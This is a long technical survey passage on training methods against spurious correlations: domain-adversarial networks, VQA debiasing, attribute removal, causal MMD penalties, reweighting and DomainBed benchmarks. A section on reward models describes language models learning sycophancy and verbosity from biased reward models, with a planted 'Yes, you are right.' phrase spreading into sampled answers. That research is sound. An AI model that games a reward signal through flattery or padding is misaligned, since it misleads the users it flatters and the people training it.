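Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, developed the method for domain adaptation. In this setting, the training data include labelled examples from one environment, the source, and unlabelled examples from another, the target, where the model will have to work. For example, the source may be labelled book reviews and the target unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. The network has three parts:

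- The feature extractor turns an input from either environment into a vector.
- The label predictor receives this vector and predicts the label. It trains on source examples only.
- The domain classifier receives the same vector and predicts which environment the example came from. It trains on examples from both.

Let L_y be the average label loss on the source, and L_d the domain classifier's average loss on the source plus its average loss on the target. The objective is

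E(θ_f, θ_y, θ_d) = L_y(θ_f, θ_y) − λ · L_d(θ_f, θ_d)

where θ_f, θ_y and θ_d are the parameters of the three parts in the order above. The feature extractor and the label predictor minimize E. The domain classifier maximizes it, which means making its own loss as small as possible. With a learning rate μ, one training step is

θ_y ← θ_y − μ · ∂L_y/∂θ_y

θ_d ← θ_d − μλ · ∂L_d/∂θ_d

θ_f ← θ_f − μ · (∂L_y/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_d/∂θ_f)

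The minus sign inside the last bracket is the only difference from ordinary training on two tasks. With a plus sign, the feature extractor would be trained to help the domain classifier. Ganin and colleagues produce the minus sign by inserting a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer leaves the feature vector unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −1 in the backward pass, so the model can be trained with standard software.

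The domain classifier is unreliable at first, so λ starts at 0 and rises to 1 by the formula 2/(1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, where p is the completed fraction of training. It reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

The method is based on a theorem that bounds the error in the target environment by the sum of three quantities, plus terms that shrink as the samples grow. The three quantities are the source error, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the two environments apart, and the lowest combined error β that any single classifier can achieve in both. Training reduces the first two.

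Ganin and colleagues report these accuracies on target images, in percent:

| Source and target | Source labels only | Domain-adversarial | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits to digits on photographic backgrounds | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic to real house numbers | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| Real house numbers to MNIST digits | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

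However, the method did not raise accuracy above about 25% when transferring from MNIST digits to house numbers. Across twelve pairs of Amazon product categories, it was on average only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than the same network without the adversary.

On Office, a small dataset of photographs of objects, target accuracy began to fall late in training while source accuracy kept rising. This overfitting was much more pronounced without the domain classifier, and Ganin and colleagues concluded that their technique "serves as a regularizer". Removing the domain classifier removes both the information about environments and the noise it adds to training, so this comparison cannot separate their effects. Training with random environment labels would remove only the information. With enough data, the domain classifier could then do no better than chance and would send no systematic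 gradient to the feature extractor, so any remaining gain would be due to the noise.

### When identical feature distributions are the wrong goal

If an adversary cannot predict the environment from the features, the features must have the same distribution in each environment. Requiring this can go wrong when the environments contain different proportions of each class. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, half the source images show cows and half show camels, while 90% of the target images show cows. A classifier that recognized the animals' shapes perfectly would make no errors in either environment, but its features would help the adversary predict the environment, because cow features are more common in the target. The adversary would be right 70% of the time if it guessed "target" for cows and "source" for camels.

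To reduce the adversary's accuracy to 50%, the feature extractor has to give camel features to 40 cow images out of every 100 target images. If the model still classifies the source perfectly, its target accuracy can then be at most 60%, whereas ordinary training on the source could have reached 100% on the target. Arjovsky and colleagues put the limit at 20%, but equal shares of predictions allow up to 60%.

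The problem does not depend on the network's details. The share of images that a model labels as cows can differ from the true share by no more than its error rate. If the predicted share is the same in both environments, the two error rates must add up to at least the difference between the true shares, here 40 percentage points. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) proves a general lower bound of this kind for any training algorithm. In the theorem behind domain-adversarial training, this error appears in β, which can't be computed without target labels. The problem therefore goes undetected during training, when the source error is zero and the adversary is at chance, as intended.

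Equal label proportions do not remove the risk, because the feature extractor could still give target cows the features of source camels, and target camels those of source cows. The distributions would match and the source error would be zero, but every target prediction would be wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a counterexample with a small source error, closely matched features and a large target error. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that even when a problem has a consistent solution, a learned representation may predict better in the source than in the target.

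In the chain X₁ → Y → X₂, matching distributions would remove the cause along with the effect. If v is the variance of X₁ and of the noise in Y, a feature b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ has variance

v[(b₁ + b₂)² + b₂²] + b₂²

This is the same for v = 10 and v = 20 only if b₁ and b₂ are both zero, so no useful linear feature remains.

Colored MNIST shows the opposite failure, in which the network keeps the spurious feature. Red and green each appear in about half the images in every environment, so the adversary cannot identify the environment from colour alone. Shape alone doesn't help it either. Only the combination differs between the training environments, because shape and colour indicate the same label in 65% of images in one and 70% in the other. The network can therefore defeat the adversary by discarding either feature. Colour predicts the label better in training, so the objective favours keeping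 colour and discarding shape, which leads to 10% accuracy in the test environment.

A variant of the method compares only examples with the same label. This solves the problem with the cows and rejects colour in Colored MNIST, because the share of red images among those with label 1 differs between the training environments. But Arjovsky and colleagues show that the variant can reject the right features when the inputs cause the label and only the distribution of the inputs changes. Penalties derived from a causal diagram compare either all examples or only those with the same label, depending on whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs.

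### VQA-CP

The adversary can also predict something other than the environment. In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives an image and a question about it. The wording of the question often indicates the likely answer, so a model can score well without using the image. For example, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) note in *Robust Visual Question Answering* that "tennis" is correct for 41% of the questions in the original VQA dataset that begin with "what sport is".

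VQA-CP, short for "VQA under changing priors", divides existing VQA data so that the frequencies of answers to each type of question differ sharply between the training and test sets. In its first version, the most common answer to "what sport" is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. This version has 370,000 questions about 205,000 images. The second version has 658,000 questions about 219,000 images. It comes from an edition of VQA that pairs most questions with two similar images that have different answers, which weakens the link between a question's wording and its answer. Ten people answered each question, and a model's answer earns full credit if at least three of them gave it.

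Ma and colleagues point out that VQA-CP has no validation set, so researchers may tune their methods on the test data. The shift is also artificial and may not resemble one that a model would encounter in practice. Because the answer distribution is reversed, a method can also raise its score just by avoiding the most common training answers, even if it makes no better use of the image.

### The question-only adversary

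Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, add an adversary that receives only the vector encoding the question and tries to predict the answer. The VQA model learns from the question and image together, while its question encoder also receives the reversed gradient of the adversary's loss:

L_VQA(question, image) − λ_Q · L_QA(question)

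The main model minimizes this expression, and the adversary minimizes L_QA. If the question vector no longer reveals the answer, the model has to get the missing information from the image.

This goal partly conflicts with the task. If the vector shows that a question is about colour, the adversary can already rule out "yes" and "two". Removing everything the adversary can use would therefore remove the type of question as well as the bias towards particular answers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed this with large λ_Q, when the model no longer recognized that "What color" calls for a colour.

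They therefore added a second term that rewards the amount by which the adversary's uncertainty about the answer exceeds that of the full model once it has the image. This term updates only the question encoder, because the rest of the model could otherwise increase it by producing overconfident answers.

The table gives percentage scores for two existing models, the Stacked Attention Network (SAN) and Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention (UpDn). The last column shows results after training and testing on ordinary VQA data.

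| Model | VQA-CP v1 | VQA-CP v2 | VQA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAN | 26.9 | 25.0 | 52.4 |
| SAN with adversary | 28.0 | 27.2 | 52.2 |
| SAN with adversary and uncertainty term | 43.4 | 33.3 | 52.3 |
| UpDn | – | 39.7 | 63.5 |
| UpDn with adversary | – | 40.1 | 60.5 |
| UpDn with adversary and uncertainty term | – | 41.2 | 62.8 |

The adversary alone had a small effect. The combination helped SAN much more, but most of the gain on VQA-CP v1 came from yes/no questions, where its score rose from 35.3% to 74.2%. On VQA-CP v2, UpDn's score rose from 42.3% to 65.5% on yes/no questions but fell from 46.1% to 35.5% on questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor numbers. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had no validation set and reported the penalty weights that performed best.

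### Gains, losses and unstable training

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, examined the adversary without the uncertainty term. They used a different implementation of UpDn and set aside 10% of the VQA-CP training data to measure accuracy on data with the same answer frequencies as in training. They also retrained the models on the original VQA datasets. Like earlier work, they chose penalty weights by test score, but they reported results for a wide range of weights.

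| Data | No adversary | Adversary | Adversary introduced gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1, test | 37.9 | 45.7 | 44.1 |
| VQA-CP v1, held-out training data | 65.8 | 46.9 | 46.5 |
| VQA v1 | 62.7 | 46.3 | 46.7 |
| VQA-CP v2, test | 38.8 | 36.3 | 42.3 |
| VQA-CP v2, held-out training data | 67.8 | 50.6 | 56.9 |
| VQA v2 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 51.9 |

Grand and Belinkov's best models gained 7.8 points on the first VQA-CP test and 3.5 on the second, but lost 18.9 and 10.9 points on the held-out training data. Ramakrishnan and colleagues had reported much smaller losses on ordinary data. Grand and Belinkov could not fully explain the discrepancy, but their models also scored higher on VQA-CP, and that improvement may have led to larger losses elsewhere.

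Grand and Belinkov traced part of the difficulty to the gradients. The adversary added so much noise to the question encoder's updates that many runs diverged when the weight on its loss exceeded 1. On VQA-CP v2, no setting beat the ordinary model until they introduced the penalty gradually. In the best schedule, the encoder trained without the penalty for 2,000 steps, and the penalty then rose steadily over the next 4,000. This scored 6.0 points higher than using the same weights from the start. On VQA-CP v1, every run with a schedule did worse than constant regularization with the same weights. They suggest that the stronger bias in v1 leads the model to overfit before a delayed penalty takes effect.

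The form of the penalty may also contribute to the instability. Reversing the gradient rewards the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong, not just uncertain. For a yes/no question, an adversary that gives each answer a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, while one that gives the correct answer only 1% has a loss of 4.6. Once the adversary corrects its mistake, the reversed gradient pushes the encoder to change again.

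The results by question type suggest that the model also learned to avoid common training answers. In VQA-CP v1, "no" is correct for roughly 90% of training questions beginning with "is there a", while "yes" is usually correct in the test set. The adversary raised the score on these questions from 16.8% to 93.4%. If "yes" is correct as often in the test set as "no" is in training, always answering "yes" would score about 90%.

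Across all yes/no questions in VQA-CP v1, the regularized model scored 77.6% on the test set but only 65.3% on held-out training data. A model that relied on the image should do about equally well on both, unless one set of images is harder. Grand and Belinkov interpret the high test score as evidence that the model learned, to some extent, to answer without language priors. The lower score on held-out data, where answer frequencies match those in training, suggests that it also overcorrected. Papers on methods that use human hints about where to look in the image also report gains on VQA-CP, and the same concern applies to those gains.

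On questions with more varied answers, the test score fell from 42.7% to 27.0%. On questions beginning "what color is the", it fell from 47.7% to 21.4%. Grand and Belinkov examined individual errors and found that the regularized model often neglected useful words. It answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture, and it failed to use the fact that mustard is yellow. In another picture, it responded to the bright orange of a parrot instead of the part of the image the question was about. Grand and Belinkov propose regularizing the opening words of a question, which carry most of the bias, more strongly than the rest.

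The adversary may also have limited ordinary overfitting. On VQA-CP v1, the unregularized model began to overfit on the test set after about 2,000 steps, but on the held-out training data only after about 3,500. Early stopping based on the held-out data would therefore train this model past its best point on the test set, and stopping it earlier might recover part of the adversary's advantage. A placebo control could train the adversary on answers shuffled between questions, leaving only noise in the reversed gradient.

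### Recovering the attribute after training

An attribute can remain in a representation even when the adversary predicts it no better than chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on Twitter messages to predict either a message's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. They trained an adversary to predict the author's race, gender or age from the encoded message. The race labels were themselves predicted from location and wording. The data were balanced, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

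After training, they froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, to recover the same attribute. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and used the same data. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

| Task and attribute | Encoder trained without adversary | Encoder trained with adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mentions, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
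| Mentions, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mentions, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

For sentiment and race, the attacker recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, although the adversary's own accuracy of 49.0% on the same messages suggested complete removal. On messages not used to train the encoder, the attacker reached 59.7%. The attacker probably did better because it trained on a fixed encoder, while the adversary trained against one that changed at every step. Elazar and Goldberg ruled out the possibility that the adversary had removed race only from the training messages, since attackers could recover it from those too. They found that messages with consistently recoverable race tended to contain rarer words, which the encoder may not have seen often enough to adjust.

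Stronger adversaries did not always help. Using five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy for sentiment and race to 54.8%, but with ten the main task did not train. When Elazar and Goldberg made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, the attacker reached 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Larger adversaries raised the attacker's accuracy again, to between 63.8% and 69.4%.

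Better OOD accuracy does not prove removal either. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, tested language models that decide whether one sentence implies another. Models often answer "yes" when the sentences share their words, although "the judge saw the actor" does not imply "the actor saw the judge". The debiasing methods in this study do not use gradient reversal. They train a weak model to capture the bias and then reduce the influence of examples that the weak model gets right. One method multiplies an example's loss by

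(1 − p_b)^γ

where p_b is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer. With γ = 2, an example with p_b = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01, and one with p_b = 0.1 has a weight of 0.81.

Mendelson and Belinkov trained a linear classifier, or probe, to detect from the model's internal representation whether all the words of the second sentence appeared in the first. For models trained on MultiNLI, one version of this debiasing method raised accuracy on misleading sentence pairs from 38.9% to 74.0%. The probe's accuracy also rose, from 88.8% to 93.0%. In six of seven combinations of bias and dataset, more robust models tended to have more detectable biases, although each comparison covered only six to eight models. Increasing γ within one method had the same effect.

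These results do not mean that the debiased models rely more on word overlap. A model may need to recognize overlap to discount it, and Mendelson and Belinkov note that the related information about negation can be useful for the task. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found, on three datasets, that every debiasing method it tested made biases easier to extract, except its own, which made several harder to extract.

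A probe shows whether information is present in a representation, but the final classifier may ignore that information. A more direct test is to change only the spurious attribute in the input and check whether the prediction changes.

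## Training based on a causal diagram

A sentiment classifier should give "tasty Mexican food" and "tasty Indian food" the same score. Veitch and colleagues turn this kind of test into a definition. Let Z be the attribute that should not affect the prediction, and let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

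f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

Training data contain only one version of each input, so we cannot check this condition directly. Veitch and colleagues instead use a causal diagram to derive a statistical pattern that every counterfactually invariant predictor must show in ordinary data, and they penalize a model for departing from it. The method works with data from a single environment, but it needs a label for Z or a stand-in for it, such as a review's star rating for its sentiment.

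### Which independence the diagram implies

A counterfactually invariant predictor can use only C, the part of the input that Z does not influence. If C is independent of Z, the prediction must therefore be independent of Z too.

We can tell whether C and Z are independent from the paths between them in the diagram. If a variable on a path is a link in a chain or a common cause, the path carries a correlation unless we hold that variable fixed. When two arrows on a path meet at a common effect, the path carries a correlation only if we hold that effect fixed.

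**The input causes the label, with confounding.** A hidden common cause U influences both Y and Z, so the path is C → Y ← U → Z. Both arrows on this path point into Y, so C and Z are independent, and the prediction must be independent of Z across all examples. Comparing only examples with the same label would create a correlation between C and Z. In the first section's example, book buyers were more cheerful and quicker to click "helpful". Among reviews with many votes, the clothing reviews probably had to be better written to get them, so in this group good writing goes with a less cheerful tone.

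**The input causes the label, with selection.** If Y and Z both affect whether an example enters the dataset, the path is C → Y → selected ← Z. The dataset contains only selected examples, which opens the path, and holding Y fixed closes it again. The prediction must therefore be independent of Z among examples with the same label. This assumes that Z does not affect Y through the text, because holding Y fixed would otherwise open another path.

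**When the label causes the input**, every path from C to Z starts with C ← Y, so holding Y fixed blocks it, whether the correlation comes from confounding or selection. The prediction must again be independent of Z among examples with the same label.

Fairness researchers call independence across all examples demographic parity, and independence within each label equalized odds. Neither guarantees counterfactual invariance, because changing Z could raise the scores of half the reviews and lower the rest in a way that changes every prediction but leaves the overall distribution the same.

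### When the penalty does not match the diagram

A small example shows how the wrong condition can hurt. Let Y and Z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let them agree in 90% of examples. The label causes a stable feature X₁ = Y + noise, and the text also contains a marker X₂ = Z. The average of the score aX₁ + bX₂ is

ay + bz among examples with Y = y and Z = z

(0.8a + b)z among all examples with Z = z

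The first average is the same for both values of z only if b = 0, which is the correct value. The second is the same only if b = −0.8a, in which case the model uses the marker in reverse and changing the marker alone changes the score by 1.6a.

A more flexible model could not avoid this loss of accuracy. As with the cows and camels, a model that predicts "positive" equally often in both groups must make errors when the true shares of positives differ. Here the shares are 90% and 10%, so average accuracy cannot exceed 60%. A model using only X₁ could come close to 100% if the noise in X₁ were small.

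### The penalty and its results

Veitch and colleagues measure departures from independence with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference in average that any function ω from a chosen class can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = max over ω of (E_P[ω] − E_Q[ω])

In practice, a kernel k(s, t) replaces the search over functions. It is close to 1 when two scores are similar and close to 0 when they are far apart. If s and s′ are scores of random examples with Z = 0, and t and t′ of random examples with Z = 1, then

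MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2E[k(s, t)]

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is zero when the two groups have the same distribution of scores. The marginal penalty compares all examples with Z = 0 to all examples with Z = 1. The conditional penalty compares them separately for each label and adds the results. Training minimizes the ordinary loss plus λ times one of these penalties, computed on each batch. An adversary could enforce the same independence, but the MMD does not require training a second network.

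Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, a pretrained language model. In one test, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words in Amazon clothing reviews, so that the suffix correlated with the star rating. This task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes changed 1.4% of predicted labels with the conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also greatly reduced accuracy.

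They then used real sentiment as the unwanted attribute and swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews. The marginal penalty made predictions more stable when the task was to predict helpfulness votes, which is causal. When the task was to predict whether a product had the tag "Clothing", which is anti-causal, the penalty made predictions less stable than ordinary training did, as in the example with the reversed marker. When they changed the correlation between sentiment and label in the test data, the matching penalty gave the best accuracy in both tasks, but it somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set.

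On MultiNLI, where negation words often signal a contradiction, the conditional penalty raised worst-group accuracy considerably and the marginal penalty did not. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave every input the same label and worst-group accuracy fell to zero.

The simple baseline was the same network trained with early stopping and no penalty. Veitch and colleagues did not use random values of Z, but the mismatched penalty is a partial control. It uses the same attribute and the same measure of discrepancy, so it should also have helped if the gains came only from a looser fit to the training data.

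They also prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor in training remains the best such predictor after a shift, if the causal relationships and label proportions stay the same. The causal case requires further assumptions about how the label arises. However, a predictor that isn't counterfactually invariant may be better in every environment. Suppose a word appears only when Y and Z are both 1. Its presence guarantees that Y is 1 in any environment, but a counterfactually invariant predictor can't use it because it also depends on Z.

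IRM uses environment labels instead of Z, so it does not require choosing between the two penalties. In the text experiments from the first section, Grunenwald and colleagues found that IRM beat ERM on reversed correlations in all nine combinations of dataset and mechanism, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The combinations included an anti-causal task with equal class proportions in every environment. The researchers trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, which makes memorization harder than in a full network.

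### Reweighting plus a penalty

Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, make the marginal penalty suitable for anti-causal data by first removing the correlation between label and attribute. They give each training example the weight

u(y, z) = P(y)P(z) / P(y, z)

In the example with the marker, the weight is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56, for examples where Y and Z agree and 0.25/0.05 = 5 where they disagree. In the weighted data, Y and Z are independent, so the average score for a given z becomes bz instead of (0.8a + b)z. The marginal penalty then requires b = 0. Every combination of label and attribute must occur in the training data, since the weight of a missing combination would be infinite.

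Reweighting alone would be enough with unlimited data, but with limited data a few heavily weighted examples make the estimates noisy. By the usual formula for effective sample size, 1,000 examples with the weights above give an average about as precise as 360 unweighted ones. Makar and colleagues add the penalty to reduce this noise.

They compare the penalty with ordinary weight decay in their argument about sample efficiency. Consider a linear model with weight vector w of length at most A, and let Δ be the difference between the average input with Z = 1 and with Z = 0 in the reweighted data. In an image task, Δ might be the average difference between water and land backgrounds. Keeping the MMD below τ limits the component of w along Δ to at most τ/‖Δ‖ without restricting the other directions, whereas weight decay limits all directions together.

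Let B_Δ be the largest extent of the inputs along Δ and B_R their largest extent in the remaining directions. Makar and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of each class of models, which measures how well the class can fit random labels on n examples:

weight decay alone: A√(B_R² + B_Δ²) / √n

weight decay and penalty: (A·B_R + τB_Δ/‖Δ‖) / √n

If B_Δ is three times B_R and τ is zero, the first bound is about 3.2 times the second. Weight decay alone would then need ten times as many examples to reach the same bound. The penalty excludes no optimal invariant predictor, so it reduces complexity without adding bias. Both formulas are upper bounds, though, so the actual complexities may not differ this much.

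The argument holds even when the training data contain no spurious correlation. In a version of Waterbirds with backgrounds assigned independently of the birds, models with the penalty were more accurate than the baselines on data like the training set. This is a regularization effect, but the background labels determine which direction the penalty restricts. If those labels were random, Δ would be close to zero and the constraint would remove little.

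When label and background agreed in 90% of training images, the full method was again the most robust, and reweighting with weight decay was the best baseline without an MMD penalty. Makar and colleagues also tested pneumonia detection in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the spurious attribute. In training, 90% of women and 10% of men had pneumonia, while in the shifted test half of each group did. The table gives the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the model scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it.

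| Method | Shifted test | Test like training |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting and marginal penalty | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Marginal penalty without reweighting | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Conditional penalty | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Reweighting and weight decay | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Weight decay alone | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| V-REx | 0.57 | 0.60 |

Reweighting accounts for 0.07 of the 0.13 gain over weight decay alone, and the penalty accounts for 0.06. Weight decay alone was probably a weak baseline, because its results varied widely over five runs and it scored 0.15 below the reweighted version on data like the training set, where the correlation with sex should have helped it. Reweighting with weight decay is the fairer comparison. The baselines did not include a run with random sex labels.

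The conditional penalty also matches the diagram, but it did worse than the full method. Makar and colleagues suspect that the penalty is hard to estimate in small batches. With balanced labels and 90% agreement, a batch of 64 images would contain about three examples of each rare combination.

### Ridge and lasso against confounding

These comparisons use weight decay as the generic alternative to a causal method. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) argues that weight decay can also reduce the effect of a hidden common cause. The argument covers both ridge regression (L2 penalty) and lasso (L1 penalty).

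Suppose Y = Xa + E, where a contains the causal coefficients. With limited data, least squares misses a because the noise E happens to correlate with X in the sample. With unlimited data and a hidden common cause, it misses a because E really does correlate with X. In both cases, the error in the coefficients is

Σ_XX⁻¹ Σ_XE

where Σ_XX is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_XE is their covariance with E. Janzing constructs a model in which many independent hidden sources affect X and E through randomly chosen coefficients. The two kinds of error then have the same distribution, with the number of sources playing the role of the sample size. A penalty that reduces overfitting therefore reduces confounding as well, and remains useful with unlimited data.

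An example with two uncorrelated inputs, whose variances are 10 and 0.1, shows why. If the hidden sources contribute equally in every direction, the typical squared error in the coefficients is 0.1 for the first input and 10 for the second. Ridge regression with λ = 1 multiplies the coefficients by 0.91 and 0.09, so it mainly shrinks the second, which has the larger error. If the true coefficients have a typical squared size of 1, the total squared error falls from 10.1 to 1.0.

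Choosing λ is difficult because cross-validation tests predictions on data with the same confounding, so it favors models that keep the confounding. Janzing instead estimates the strength of confounding from the regression vector. When confounding is strong, this vector tends to point in directions where the inputs vary little. In simulations with 30 inputs and 1,000 examples, Janzing counted a result as a success if it was clearly closer to the causal coefficients than both least squares and a vector of zeros. Ridge succeeded in 69% of cases with Janzing's method and 8% with cross-validation, while lasso succeeded in 55% and 15%. Janzing also removed alcohol content from data about red wine to create confounding. On these data, the relative error fell from about 0.8 to 0.45 with ridge and 0.35 with lasso.

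Janzing asks readers not to quote the result without its strong assumptions. The confounding must have no preferred direction, which is not true of a spurious feature like a large green background. The argument also does not cover features that are effects of the label. For example, in the chain X₁ → Y → X₂ with v = 10, the ridge weight on the effect X₂ is more than twice the weight on the cause X₁ for every λ.

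Vankadara, Rendsburg and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolation and Regularization for Causal Learning*, examine when the advice to regularize more strongly is right. They write β for the causal coefficients, β̃ for the coefficients that best predict the observed data, and define the strength of confounding as

ζ = 1 − (β·β̃)/‖β̃‖²

If the causal and confounding effects are unrelated, ζ lies between 0 and 1 in high dimensions. Whenever ζ is positive, the best penalty for causal prediction is stronger than the best one for ordinary prediction, and it increases with ζ. Interpolation cannot be optimal in this case. If ζ is 1 or more, the best penalty is infinite, so it is better to learn nothing from the data. If β = 2β̃, however, ζ is −1 because confounding hides part of the causal effect, and a weaker penalty is better.

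Ridge is still a generic regularizer, but these results mean that its gains under a change of distribution can come from less confounding instead of less memorization.

### Penalties for reward models

Recent work applies these ideas to reward models, which score the answers of a language model. Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. The reward model assigns a probability of σ(r(A) − r(B)) to answer A being better than answer B, where r is the score. Developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. If people tended to prefer longer answers in the training pairs, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model then learns to be wordy.

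Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, add the MMD penalty to reward-model training. To address length, they sort answers by length into 10 to 30 bins and penalize differences in score distribution between every pair of bins. Their causal diagram leads to a marginal penalty, but they also test a conditional version that treats preferred and rejected answers separately.

In a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, they added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 answers per question. All 50 answers contained the phrase for 92.7% of questions with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the conditional one. The better result for the conditional penalty fits the analysis by Veitch and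 colleagues. In this test the preference label determines where the phrase appears, so a good model's scores should be independent of the phrase only among answers with the same label.

In the length experiment, which had the strongest simple baseline, Wang and colleagues compared 60 models trained with the MMD penalty to 56 trained with an ordinary reward model. They added a direct length penalty to most of the 56 and varied its strength, along with other training settings. The MMD models achieved better trade-offs between answer length and win rate.

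For sentiment classification, Wang and colleagues filtered the data so that every positive review mentioned a concept, such as food. The conditional penalty reduced the bias towards all nine concepts tested, but in film reviews that mentioned music, accuracy fell from 74.0% to 55.7%. A classifier close to random guessing also has little concept bias, so the lower bias is not a success there. The marginal penalty reduced the bias less but raised accuracy on the same reviews to 88.4%. They did not report a placebo control, such as assigning answers to bins at random.

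*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the reward model's representation into causal and non-causal parts. The model's predicted rewards depended much less on answer length and sycophancy than those of strong baselines.

### Editing the inputs

Counterfactual data augmentation changes the training data instead of penalizing the model. For example, we can swap the male and female names in a text, keep its label, and train on both versions. This teaches counterfactual invariance directly, instead of enforcing an independence condition that doesn't guarantee it, but it works only if the edit changes nothing else that matters. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) edits the text at test time instead. When the task is to predict occupation from a biography, a language model changes the names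 and pronouns and keeps the description of the job.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that uses augmentation to train a reward model without a list of spurious attributes. A language model first writes a rubric of the qualities that should determine the score, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to make one of these qualities better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

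Such a rewrite may also change length or style. Crome therefore takes pairs of answers, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them as a tie. Neither answer is relevant to the new question, so any preference between them must come from superficial properties. If d is the difference between the two scores, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

which is smallest when d is zero. Before training, Srivastava and colleagues keep only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong.

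The table compares Crome with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier augmentation method that adds comparisons unrelated to the question. All the models are based on Gemma-2-9B, and the figures are percent accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better answer.

| Category | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
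| Difficult chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |

The average gain over RRM was smaller with Qwen2.5-7B, at 1.1 percentage points, and Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat with that model. reWordBench tests for spurious correlations more directly by changing the wording or adding irrelevant text without changing the meaning. Crome did better on 21 of the 23 kinds of change.

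Training on the rewritten answers without any ties gave worse results on both benchmarks, so the ties contribute something beyond the rewrites. When Srivastava and colleagues had the weaker Gemma-3-27B write the new answers instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome still averaged 85.2% on RewardBench, above RRM's 82.5%. Crome's gain is therefore less likely to have come only from a stronger model's knowledge, although the rewrites still contain a language model's judgement about what makes an answer good.

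The main experiments had no placebo control. One such control could have the same language model write the same number of new pairs about randomly chosen qualities. Another could attach the tie labels to random pairs with their original questions, which would discourage large score differences in general without teaching the reward model which differences are superficial.

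## How the methods compare with well-tuned ordinary training

Most of the gains described so far come from papers that introduce a method and also choose the baseline. The choice of baseline greatly affects the size of the reported gain. On Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 60% in one of the papers in the first section, 71% in another, and 81% in a 2026 comparison. A fair test gives ERM the same network, data and amount of tuning as the methods it is compared with.

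### DomainBed

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) reports such a test for domain generalization, the task of predicting well in an environment that contributed no training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also co-wrote the IRM paper. Their software, DomainBed, compares ERM with 13 other methods on seven image datasets. Other researchers have since used it for further tests, including some with noisy labels.

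| Dataset | Task | Environments |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Digits, two classes | Three strengths of the colour correlation |
| Rotated MNIST | Digits | Six angles of rotation |
| PACS | Seven kinds of object | Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches |
| VLCS | Five kinds of object | Four photograph collections |
| Office-Home | 65 kinds of object | Art, clip art, product pictures, real-world photographs |
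| Terra Incognita | Wild animals | Camera-trap locations |
| DomainNet | Many kinds of object | Six styles of picture |

The search works as follows:

1. Hold out one environment for testing and train on the others. Do this for every environment in turn.
2. For each method and held-out environment, draw 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and penalty weight, and train a model with each.
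3. Pick one of the 20 models by a fixed rule.
4. Repeat the whole study three times with new random choices, and report the average.

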